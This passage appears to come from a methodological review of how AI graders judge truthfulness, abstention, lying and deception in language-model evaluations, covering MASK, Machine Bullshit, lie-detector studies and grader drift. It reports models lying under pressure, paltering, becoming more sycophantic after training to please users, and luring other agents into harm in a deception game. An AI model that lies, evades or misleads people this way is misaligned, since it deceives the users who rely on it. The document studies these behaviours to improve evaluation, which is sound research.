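However, the four large models were badly overconfident when tested with stated penalties of 3 and 9. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use.

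The proposal sets the score for each label, but graders still have to choose the label. The researchers acknowledge that their three categories don't handle wording such as "I would guess". They also leave out errors that depend on what the user meant, such as an answer about mobile phones to a question about landlines. Penalties make it more important that graders agree about vague answers. With a penalty of 3, "around 100k" scores 0 if graded as an abstention and −3 if graded as wrong. If one answer in ten is like this, the choice changes the average score by 0.3, which is as much as GPT-5's entire score with the consistency check and a penalty of 1.

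### Which replies count as abstentions?

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) tested whether smaller models follow a stated rule that gives credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to penalising errors. The main experiments used 1,000 short factual questions and twelve versions of four openly available models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The models mostly didn't abstain more when the penalty for wrong answers was higher. With a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is weighing its confidence against the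 penalty. These results may not apply to the largest models, which abstained more as the threshold rose in Kalai and colleagues' experiment.

Moon also compared three graders. Two were AI models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b, which both used a SimpleQA prompt and decided from the content of a reply whether it was an abstention. The third was a simple program that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure" in the first sentence. On about 3,300 replies, the two AI graders agreed 97.5% of the time about which were abstentions. The program agreed with Qwen 93.8% of the time, which also sounds high, but using it changed the conclusion on two of the study's hypotheses:

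| Hypothesis | With Qwen's labels | With the program's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Models answer more often when their stated confidence is above the threshold | Supported, though the effect is small (6 percentage points) | Not supported (−3 points) |
| Models decline more correct answers than they would if they followed their own prior estimate of whether they know the answer | Not supported | Supported, but only four of the twelve models had enough abstentions to test |

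Overall agreement hid the problem because the disagreements were concentrated in certain models. When the prompt didn't specify how to abstain, Qwen classified about 20% of replies as abstentions, and well over a third of these didn't state the abstention in the first sentence. This was true of nearly all the abstentions from three of the four model families, so the program found almost none of them.

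When the two graders disagreed, the program was usually wrong. Moon compared the graders with adjudicated labels for 240 randomly chosen replies, on which Qwen was right 97% of the time and the program 84%. On another 60 replies where the two disagreed, Qwen was right 87% of the time and the program 10%. But the program was measuring something slightly different, namely whether the model openly declared that it was abstaining. An evaluator may care about that, since users can easily miss an undeclared abstention.

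The 97.5% figure also has limits. The two AI graders used the same prompt, so they were given the same conventions for answers like "around 100k". Moon notes that nobody has tested whether gpt-oss-20b's labels would lead to the same conclusions about the two hypotheses as Qwen's.

### Do AI graders mark down hedged answers?

A rubric may tell graders to accept a correct answer that begins with "I think", but AI graders could still prefer confident wording. Lee and colleagues reported such a bias in 2025 using a test called EMBER. According to Datta and Baitalik's summary in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026), AI graders penalised expressions of uncertainty both when grading single answers and when comparing two.

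Datta and Baitalik examined whether the same happens in other languages. Their test, PolyJudge-Uncertain, starts with 320 factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The researchers wrote a confident and a hedged version of each answer in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), for a total of 5,120 items. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, also saw the reference answer.

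A pilot seemed to confirm the bias, but it disappeared in the full test:

| | Items | Correct confident answers accepted | Correct hedged answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 80 | 95% | 60% |
| Full test | 5,120 | 99.84% | 99.92% |

Datta and Baitalik read the errors in the pilot and found that some of the hedged sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi, so GPT-4o-mini could have misread them. They rewrote the sentence templates in simpler language and added checks before running the full test. The pilot also used only five questions, which gives 20 correct answers in each style, so the gap between 95% and 60% comes from seven answers. The researchers changed the templates and the set of questions at the same time, so it isn't certain how much of the gap the faulty sentences explain.

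The bias toward confident answers remained when GPT-4o-mini compared two answers. When both were correct and only the style differed, it chose the confident one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and called the other four a tie, even though it had accepted nearly all of the same answers when it graded them individually. But it chose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one only twice in 1,280 comparisons.

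The full test covers only one AI grader and short answers with a reference answer, so it doesn't refute EMBER. An AI grader with no reference answer might take a hedge as a sign that the answer is wrong. Still, the results suggest that hedging does little harm in tests like SimpleQA, which label each answer separately. The risk is greater when developers use an AI grader's comparisons to rank or train models, because a model could then win by dropping its hedges.

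### How likely is "probably"?

A grader could treat a hedge as a statement of probability instead of ignoring it. "It's probably X" would then be a better answer than "It's certainly X" if X is false. But the grader would have to decide how likely "probably" means, and people and AI models give different figures.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 10,000 hedged statements written by AI models, with wording such as "probably" and "might". Five people rated how confident each statement sounded, from 0 to 100. The researchers then asked AI models to rate a selection of the statements and compared their ratings with the human averages. The typical gaps below are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report:

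| Rater | Typical gap from the human average |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, asked directly for a confidence score | 13.5 points |
| GPT-5, with an earlier study's prompt about how decisive the statement is | 16.7 points |
| GPT-5-mini, asked directly | 13.9 points |
| GPT-5-mini, with the earlier prompt | 19.6 points |
| A small model trained on human ratings | 7.1 points |

Gaps of this size can change a score a lot. The Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Suppose people take "probably" to mean 70% and an AI grader takes it to mean 57%. If the claim is false, the penalty is 0.70² = 0.49 on the human reading and 0.57² = 0.32 on the AI grader's. If the claim is true, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.18. The AI grader would penalize false hedged claims too little and true ones too much.

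The human averages also hide a lot of disagreement. Tao and colleagues kept only 12,762 of 50,000 ratings after discarding those more than one standard deviation from the average of their most reliable raters. Many of the discarded ratings were surely careless, since some people had given 100 to a statement that refused to answer. But the same filter would remove someone who honestly takes "probably" to mean little more than even odds. The study therefore shows much more clearly how far AI models are from a typical reader than how far readers are from one another.

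Several of the same researchers tried to preserve that disagreement in a later paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026). They represent a hedged statement by a range of probabilities instead of a single number, using a Beta distribution, which is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average reading is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a larger sum $\alpha+\beta$ means that readers agree more closely. With $\alpha=14$ and $\beta=6$, the average is 70% and readers typically differ from it by about 10 percentage points. With $\alpha=1.4$ and $\beta=0.6$, the average is still 70%, but readers typically differ from it by about 26 points. However, Yeh and colleagues used AI models as the readers when they built their list of hedges, so the spread they recorded may not match the spread among people.

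## How does a grader's interpretation affect measures of honesty and lying?

A model is honest when it says what it believes, so a grader measuring honesty has to interpret both what the model asserted and what it believes. Graders can look up facts but not a model's beliefs, which they usually infer from its other answers, its written reasoning or the information in its prompt.

Some developers have left the model's beliefs out of their honesty tests. For example, Ren and colleagues point out that Anthropic described its honesty tests in the 2023 model card for Claude 2 as checking for "accurate and factual information".

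### One evasive reply, three definitions

Suppose a car dealer's chatbot has a note in its instructions that a certain car was in a serious accident. A customer asks, "Has this car been in an accident?" The chatbot replies, "It passed a full inspection last month", which is true.

| Dishonesty means | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| stating what one believes false | honest | The car did pass the inspection |
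| intending to mislead | unclear | It depends on why the chatbot avoided the question |
| leaving out what matters | dishonest | The customer asked about accidents and didn't hear about one |

To judge the middle row, graders need evidence from outside the reply. If the chatbot had written in its reasoning that mentioning the accident would lose the sale, most graders would call the reply dishonest. But it might instead have assumed it wasn't allowed to discuss a car's history.

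Graders can also disagree about what the chatbot asserted. Many customers would take its reply to mean "no". A grader who reads it that way would label the reply a lie even under the narrowest definition, because the chatbot had information that the answer was "yes".

### How MASK identifies a lie

MASK, the honesty test by Ren and colleagues, uses the narrow definition. Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition with a gap to fill, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%". The procedure is:

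1. **Pressure prompt.** The evaluator puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false about the proposition.
2. **Belief prompt.** The evaluator asks about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, there are two more questions about related details.
3. **Mapping.** An AI grader reads each answer and decides how it fills the gap: "was", "was not" or no clear answer.
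4. **Comparison.** A program checks whether the statement made under pressure matches the belief. If the two differ, the model lied.

Ren and colleagues found direct comparisons by an AI grader unreliable, so they had the grader interpret only one answer at a time, without deciding whether the model lied.

Their definition of lying also requires that the speaker wants someone to believe the statement, but no grader checks this. The researchers tried to ensure it by choosing situations where a false statement would plausibly mislead someone and avoiding obvious fiction. In one group of examples, the prompt gives the model the facts, like the dealer's note about the accident. For these examples, the evaluator skips the belief prompt and assumes that the model believes what it was told.

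To test the AI grader, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand at every step that relied on it and worked out each example's final result from their own labels. Their results matched the automated ones for 86.4% of examples, so about one in seven differed. If all the differences went in the same direction, the lying rate would be off by almost 14 percentage points. It would be off by much less if they largely cancelled out, but an agreement rate can't show which happened.

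### Where vague statements go

Under MASK's rules, "some people say" is too noncommittal to count as an answer, while "all scientific evidence indicates" is definite. A statement that begins "most studies suggest" falls between the two, so the AI grader has to decide whether it counts. If the grader finds no clear answer, the program records the model as evasive, as it probably would for the reply about the inspection.

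An evasive answer doesn't count as a lie, but it stays in the total:

$$\text{honesty score}=1-\frac{\text{lies}}{\text{all examples}}$$

A model can raise its score by being vague. Suppose a model is honest in 30 of 100 examples, lies in 40 and gives vague answers in the other 30. Its lying rate is 40%. If another grader thinks 10 of the vague answers commit the model to a falsehood, the rate rises to 50%.

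The published results, which cover models from early 2025 and before, show how much this group matters. The last two columns follow from the others:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lies as a share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% | 33.4% | 38.9% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
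| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the lowest lying rate in the full results and so the best honesty score, but it also has the lowest rate of honest answers. Llama 3.1 405B lied less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only because it gave fewer definite answers.

The "neither" category includes cases where the model's neutral answers were too inconsistent to count as a belief, which is common for small models. When Ren and colleagues excluded those cases, larger models still tended to lie more, though the correlation was weaker. This reanalysis still counted evasive answers in the model's favour.

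### Finding out what a model believes

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested methods for detecting lies and defined a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Under this definition, a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Researchers often test lie detectors on models trained to behave deceptively. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of these models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

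They therefore trained their own models and tested the beliefs indirectly. One model had learned to treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the form a woman would use. On questions like this, where the user's gender affected the answer but nobody asked about it, models trained to assume a particular gender acted on that assumption 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with a newer one.

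An AI grader usually has less information. Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro read conversations in which models answered trivia questions, some under instructions to lie and some under instructions to be honest. The grader saw any reasoning the model wrote out, but not those instructions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 98% for the reasoning model Kimi K2.6. For Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, it was 53%, barely better than guessing, probably because a wrong answer to a trivia question looks the same whether the model is lying or mistaken.

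Evaluators can also ask the model about its earlier statements. When Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o after removing the pressure, its replies matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive ones. But some models confess too readily. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden habits it hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations, it confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers.

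Ambiguous questions can cause a model to be labeled as lying when it isn't. An existing dataset, Harm Pressure Choice, uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics. It labels a model as lying if the model picks the correct answer when the question sounds harmless and a wrong one when it sounds harmful. This works only if each question has one correct answer, because a model can switch between two defensible answers without lying. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the underlying questions. It flagged 20% as having the wrong answer marked correct, and another 8% as ambiguous or having several correct answers.

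The same checker disputed the marked answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checker may be wrong in some of these cases, but manual spot checks of the questions found a similarly high error rate.

### Grading an attempt to mislead

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) defined deception by intent. The main grader, GPT-5-Nano, read the question, the model's reasoning, its answer and a reference. To label an answer deceptive, the grader had to identify who would be misled, what false belief that person would form, and what evidence showed that the model meant to mislead them. Even a true statement could be labeled deceptive. If the evidence was unclear, the answer counted as non-deceptive. The chatbot's reply about the inspection would probably be labeled deceptive if its reasoning included a plan to hide the accident, and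 non-deceptive otherwise.

This definition picks out different answers from the narrow one. Asad and colleagues asked each model how likely its own answer was to be true. One test used DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios in which models face conflicting motives, with neutral instructions that didn't ask for falsehoods. In that test, Qwen3-32B rated its flagged answers 35% likely to be true on average, compared with 81% for the others. GPT-OSS-20B rated its 27 flagged answers 78% likely to be true on average, compared with 76% for the others. If those ratings are sincere, few of GPT-OSS-20B's flagged answers were lies in MASK's sense, though they could still be misleading.

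Asad and colleagues then gave the same rubric and 600 of the same answers to three more AI graders. GPT-5-Nano had flagged about half of the 600. The other shares in this table follow from the agreement figures in the paper:

| Grader | Labelled deceptive | Agreement with GPT-5-Nano | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 47% | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 45% | 80.2% | 0.60 |
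| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 25% | 69.5% | 0.39 |

Gemini and GPT-5-Nano disagreed mostly in one direction. GPT-5-Nano flagged about 166 answers that Gemini cleared, while Gemini flagged only about 17 that GPT-5-Nano cleared. Random mistakes would be more evenly split. Gemini seems to have required stronger evidence of intent, although both graders had the same written standard. On this sample, using Gemini instead of GPT-5-Nano halves the measured deception rate.

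Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed more with each other (kappa 0.80) than with GPT-5-Nano. Asad and colleagues therefore describe their deception rates as upper bounds relative to stricter graders. The graded answers have no established correct labels.

### Leaving out the unclear cases

In their main text, Asad and colleagues validate GPT-5-Nano against people, with an F1 score of 0.916. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are really deceptive with the share of deceptive answers that the grader catches. The figures they report fit 136 deceptive answers caught, 17 missed and 8 false alarms:

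$$F_1=\frac{2\times 136}{2\times 136+17+8}=0.916$$

People could also label an answer "unclear", and the researchers removed those answers before calculating the score. As a result, the score doesn't test whether GPT-5-Nano followed its rule to label unclear cases non-deceptive. If people had found 40 answers unclear and GPT-5-Nano had flagged 20 of them as deceptive, counting those 20 as false alarms would lower the F1 to 0.86. The real effect depends on how many answers people found unclear and how many of those GPT-5-Nano flagged.

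The people also used a different standard from GPT-5-Nano. They were told to call an answer deceptive if it left the reader with a misleading impression, and not to infer intent, whereas GPT-5-Nano needed evidence of intent. This difference would likely lead people to flag more answers, which is consistent with GPT-5-Nano's 17 misses and 8 false alarms, though the numbers are small. The score shows that the two standards usually gave the same label on answers that people found clear. It is weaker evidence of how well GPT-5-Nano recognises intent.

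### Half-truths and weasel words

Cooney and colleagues tell their AI grader that evasion and vagueness are not lies unless the model asserts something it believes to be false. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, count much of the same behaviour against the model. They borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth, and have an AI grader, o3-mini, look for four kinds:

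- **Empty rhetoric** sounds persuasive but has no substance.
- **Paltering** means misleading someone with true statements that leave out key context.
- **Weasel words** are vague or evasive wording, including "some", "many", "might" and "could".
- **Unverified claims** are confident assertions without enough evidence.

The chatbot's reply about the inspection is a typical case of paltering. *Did you lie?* would count it as a lie only if the grader read it as a "no".

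A grader who applies the rule about weasel words literally could also mark down honest hedges. In one of Liang and colleagues' scenarios, the assistant recommends a supplement that isn't fully tested and may have mild side effects. An accurate answer has to include a word like "may". Whether that word is evasive depends on how much the assistant knows.

Liang and colleagues also measure indifference to truth directly. Let $r$ be the correlation between the probability that a model assigns to a statement and whether it claims that the statement is true. Their Bullshit Index is

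$$BI=1-|r|$$

An honest model has an $r$ near 1 and a consistent liar has an $r$ near −1, so both have an index near 0. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs has an index near 1. The index therefore doesn't measure how often a model lies, and the researchers check the sign of $r$ to tell honest models from liars.

To measure a model's honesty, a grader has to decide what the model claimed. In a simulated shop, customers asked about product features, and an AI grader classified each answer as claiming that the product had the feature, claiming that it didn't, or uncertain. When the assistant had no information about the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it 20.9% of the time. After training to please users, it did so 84.5% of the time. Some answers were borderline. For example, when a customer asked which televisions had HDR, a display feature missing from all the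 product descriptions, the trained model replied that two of them "are likely to have HDR capability". One grader could call that a positive claim and another could call it uncertain. Borderline answers probably don't explain most of the increase, since it was so large and other answers were blunt. In one of these, the model stated that all three microwaves had a quick-start button, although the information for one of them didn't specify this.

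### Do people recognise misleading answers?

Liang and colleagues had 1,200 people judge 30 answers, with ten people for each answer and category. In a separate check, 300 people read o3-mini's verdicts and reasons and then indicated whether they agreed:

| Category | Agreement among people (alpha) | o3-mini matched the majority | People who agreed after reading o3-mini's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
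| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 70% | 96% |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 70% | 92% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 83% | 90% |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 90% | 89% |

People who judged the answers on their own agreed little better than chance. This may be partly because they saw only the user's question and the assistant's answer. In some scenarios the assistant had information that the user didn't, and people can hardly recognise paltering without knowing what the assistant left out.

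o3-mini matched the majority in every case where at least 80% of people agreed. Like the F1 score without unclear answers, this describes the easy cases.

The figures in the last column look much better, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing o3-mini's reasons first probably influenced people. The check shows that people found those reasons acceptable, but they might also have accepted reasons for the opposite verdict. Showing a second group the opposite reasons would have been a good test.

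*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, has a similar problem. Crowdworkers judged whether AI graders' findings were correct. When two crowdworkers rated the same transcript, they agreed 76% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.14. Each agreed with the AI graders more often than with the other crowdworker. The AI graders may have been closer to a typical judgement than any one crowdworker was, or people may tend to accept whatever finding they are shown.

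Experts can agree much more closely, at least on some subjects. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts in AI deception labelled answers to DeceptionBench scenarios using a protocol based on a theory of deception between people. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.93 for scenarios about the economy and 0.55 for those about education.

### When silence counts as deception

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest definition of deception. In its game, four AI agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is the "death room", where an agent loses a point. Only one agent, the informed agent, knows which room is the death room. Nobody tells it to deceive the others, but it counts as deceptive if it neither shares this knowledge nor uses it to help them.

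As in MASK, AI graders interpret the messages and a program applies the definition. Three AI graders label what each message proposes or claims, without knowing which room is the death room. The program then combines their labels with the record of the game. If D is the death room, the rules give these results:

| What the informed agent does | Category | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Says "D is the death room" | Disclosed | honest |
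| Says "I have a bad feeling about D" | Hinted | honest |
| Proposes a plan that leaves D empty, without giving a reason | Redirected | honest |
| Says only "I won't take D" | Withheld | deceptive |
| Says nothing | Withheld | deceptive |
| Suggests that another agent take D | Lured | deceptive |

Another agent might take either "I have a bad feeling about D" or "I won't take D" as a warning, but the rules treat one as honest and the other as deceptive.

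The eight models that played the informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 games. A definition that counted only false statements would give a much lower figure. Only one game was categorized as a false statement about a room or the agent's own knowledge, and three as a false offer to take the death room. Some games in other categories may also have included a false statement, so these four don't give an exact lying rate. In most of the deceptive games, the agent suggested the death room to others or kept quiet about it.

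The definition of deception also affects how models compare. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 were both deceptive in 100% of their games. Claude mostly lured others into the death room (90% of its games), while Grok mostly withheld information (69%). If withholding didn't count, Grok's rate would fall to 31% and Claude's would still be at least 90%. Casey and colleagues report each category separately, so readers can apply a narrower definition.

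Some rules leave graders with difficult choices. Suppose the informed agent has hinted that D is risky, and another agent proposes going there anyway. If the informed agent accepts that plan, it still counts as honest, because the other agent had a warning. If it suggests D itself, the game counts as "mixed" despite the earlier warning. A grader could read a reply such as "Sure, you could take D" as either an acceptance or a new suggestion. Mixed games count as neither honest nor deceptive but stay in the total, so they lower the deception rate, as evasive answers do in MASK.

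Graders also need to know whether to judge a message as it was written or as it was received. The game cuts off long messages without telling the sender, so an agent can write a warning that nobody receives. Casey and colleagues judge the informed agent by what it wrote, including any text that was cut off. Judging it by what the others received would have changed the category in 13 of the 392 games.

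The three AI graders led to the same category in 346 of the games (88%). Three people also classified 24 games and matched the automated category 85% of the time on average, or 91% when the only choices were honest, deceptive or mixed. With so few games, one game changes a person's agreement rate by about four percentage points. For paltering, Liang and colleagues' AI grader matched the majority of people only 70% of the time, perhaps because missing context is harder to check for than a named room.

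## Does a grader keep the same standard over time?

Evaluators often compare a model's truthfulness score with last month's, which only makes sense if the grader applied the same standard both times. The comparison can be misleading if the grader, whether a person or an AI, has started to interpret claims differently.

### People revise their standards as they grade

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine developers use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic checks. In the standard task, an AI model had extracted named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. The developers chose or wrote criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and then saw how well the checks matched their marks.

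Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two developers required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with even one entity that wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another developer began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

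Drift like this can distort a comparison between two models. If a grader reads all of model A's answers first and becomes more lenient along the way, model B is held to a lower standard. Shuffling the answers spreads the drift over both models, and regrading the early answers under the final standard removes it. But consistent labels don't prove that a grader's standard has stayed the same. One developer twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier marks, without believing it was bad.

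It isn't clear whether criteria drift is a sign that graders are unreliable or that they are learning. Shankar and colleagues doubt that graders would settle on fixed criteria if they had more time, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see. Their sessions lasted about an hour, so they couldn't test this.

For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) had five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users write criteria for judging a chatbot's answers after reading only the request, then revise them after reading three answers. Five AI models did the same. Some of the revisions look like learning. One dietitian added a rule that an answer should call a food's added sugar "high", not "likely high", if it exceeds 20% of the recommended daily value. That rule would have been hard to think of before reading an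 answer that said "likely high".

Other revisions seem to copy the answers. Both people and AI models revised their criteria to include features that the answers happened to have, such as clear headings. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They didn't test whether the revised criteria led to better grades. Researchers could check by applying the old and new criteria to fresh answers and having independent experts judge the labels that differ.

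In a truthfulness test, adding a rule for an overlooked case seems fairly harmless if the grader regrades the earlier answers. Relaxing "all" to "most" because the model often fails is more worrying, since the standard then depends on the model being tested.

### Repeated runs of the same AI grader

AI graders can be inconsistent even when nobody changes the model or the prompt. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three openly available graders three times each with identical prompts and settings. The test closest to truthfulness was SummaC, in which the grader decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article. The table shows each grader's agreement with itself (Krippendorff's alpha) and its balanced accuracy against human labels:

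| Grader | Agreement with itself | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, no random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Agreement was lower on MT-Bench, where the grader chooses the better of two conversations. Even Qwen, the most consistent grader, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. All three models are now old, and Haldar and Hockenmaier didn't test any commercial ones.

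Much of the inconsistency comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies in which graders repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that turning off random sampling makes graders less accurate. Their evidence is weak, because accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than it typically varies between runs.

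Majority voting helped more, but it can only correct errors that the grader makes in a minority of runs. If a grader mislabels a claim with probability $q$ on each independent run, the majority of three runs is wrong with probability

$$q^3+3q^2(1-q)$$

Voting lowers the error rate from 30% to about 22% on a claim that the grader usually gets right, but raises it from 70% to 78% on one that it usually gets wrong. Suppose an AI grader usually reads "productivity" as output per hour but sometimes as output per worker. A vote will nearly always favour output per hour, even if the author meant output per worker, and the evaluator will no longer see that the grader's reading varied.

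Random variation in a grader's scores largely averages out over a whole test. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini graded samples of 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% confidence interval for the average factual-correctness score was only 0.009 wide.

But averaging repeated scores doesn't remove a grader's tendency to be too harsh or too lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved graders' average severity by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale. The graders repeated their scores reliably, but the scores were often too high or too low, depending on the grader. The study concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate." *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also found that repeated runs add little when a grader tends to make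 the same mistakes each time.

### How much one sentence in the prompt can matter

Evaluators can also change a grader's standard without replacing the model. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had AI models mark a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had marked each student's work, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35.

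The normal prompt told the AI grader that it was "a strict but fair teaching assistant". A harsher, three-sentence version called it a "HARSH teaching assistant" and told it to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work and never to give partial credit if the task didn't run correctly. With this version, 14 of 17 openly available models made average errors of at least 8 points. Three of them gave almost every student zero.

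To find the cause, the researchers tested the sentences separately on three models. The table shows the average error in points, compared with the average of the two human marks:

| Instructions | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral-Small-24B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 7.49 | 3.66 | 7.31 |
| "HARSH" sentence only | 9.37 | 5.62 | 8.46 |
| "HARSH" and minimum score | 15.55 | 10.33 | 23.45 |
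| "HARSH" and no partial credit | 12.92 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
| All three sentences | 20.26 | 26.03 | 26.04 |

An error of about 26 points means that the grader gave everyone zero. The two policy sentences caused most of the error. When the researchers kept both sentences and replaced "HARSH" with "STRICT", "RIGOROUS" or "FAIR", the error changed by only about 1 to 2 points, and Mistral still failed nearly everyone even with "FAIR".

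Leading commercial models were much steadier. The harsh prompt raised GPT-5.5's error from 2.43 to 4.43 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. On a second exam, in machine learning, the same prompt made ten of the 17 open models worse. The other seven improved because they had been marking too generously. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a stricter prompt brings scores closer to human ones.

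The exact numbers don't apply to truthfulness tests. The exam had a 35-point scale and a detailed partial-credit scheme, which the prompt's last sentence contradicted, whereas many truthfulness graders choose between two or three labels. But truthfulness prompts also contain policy sentences, such as a rule to reject any claim that the reference doesn't fully support. Valjakka and colleagues saw large changes in labels when they changed such a rule. An evaluator who adds one should treat the result as a new grader, even if the underlying model is the same.

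### Did the model change, or the grader?

Li's method is for companies that monitor a chatbot continuously. A cheap AI grader scores every answer and a stronger one scores a sample. To tell a worse chatbot from a harsher strong grader, the company uses a fixed set of old answers with human ratings:

1. Before monitoring starts, the strong grader scores the whole fixed set, and the company records the average gap between its scores and the human ratings.
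2. During monitoring, the current version of the grader regularly re-scores a randomly chosen answer from the set.
3. One alarm goes off if the chatbot's scores fall too far, and another if the grader's gap from the human ratings changes.
4. If the grader alarm goes off first, or within a set number of answers after the chatbot alarm, the method blames the grader. If only the chatbot alarm goes off, or the grader alarm comes later than that, it blames the chatbot.

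The waiting period in step 4 is called the guard window. It is needed because a harsher grader also lowers the chatbot's scores and can set off the chatbot alarm first.

The grader alarm works like a series of bets. Let $y_i$ be the grader's new score for an old answer and $h_i$ the human rating, both from 0 to 1. Li rescales the gap between them to $g_i=(y_i-h_i+1)/2$ and writes $q_0$ for its original average. A bet that the grader has become harsher starts with a stake of 1, and after $n$ re-scored answers it is worth

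$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(q_0-g_i)\bigr)$$

The size of each bet, $\lambda_i$, may depend only on earlier results. Suppose $q_0$ is 0.5, $\lambda_i$ is 1, and the grader now scores an answer 0.2 below the human rating. Then $g_i$ is 0.4 and the bet's value grows by 10%. If the grader hasn't changed, gains and losses balance on average, so $W_n$ has an expected value of 1. A separate bet tests whether the grader has become more lenient.

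By Ville's inequality, the probability that a fair bet *ever* grows to $1/\alpha$ times its starting value is at most $\alpha$, so it has at most a 1% chance of ever growing to 100 times that value. This makes the test "anytime-valid", meaning the company can look at the result after every answer and stop whenever it likes without raising the risk of a false alarm above the stated limit. Repeating an ordinary significance test does raise that risk. When Li repeated one with a 5% error rate on data with no change in the grader, it gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other.

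Li tested two real changes on ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries. One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the strong grader. The other kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave it a stricter prompt, which included the rule "when torn, choose the lower". These were the effects on the ratings closest to truthfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Change | Rating | Average shift | Identical scores before and after |
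|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Correctness of answers | −0.008 | 70% |
| New model | Accuracy of summaries | +0.031 | 84% |
| Stricter prompt | Correctness of answers | −0.120 | 55% |
| Stricter prompt | Accuracy of summaries | −0.097 | 66% |

The new model gave a different score to 30% of the answers, but the average correctness score hardly changed, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed these changes.

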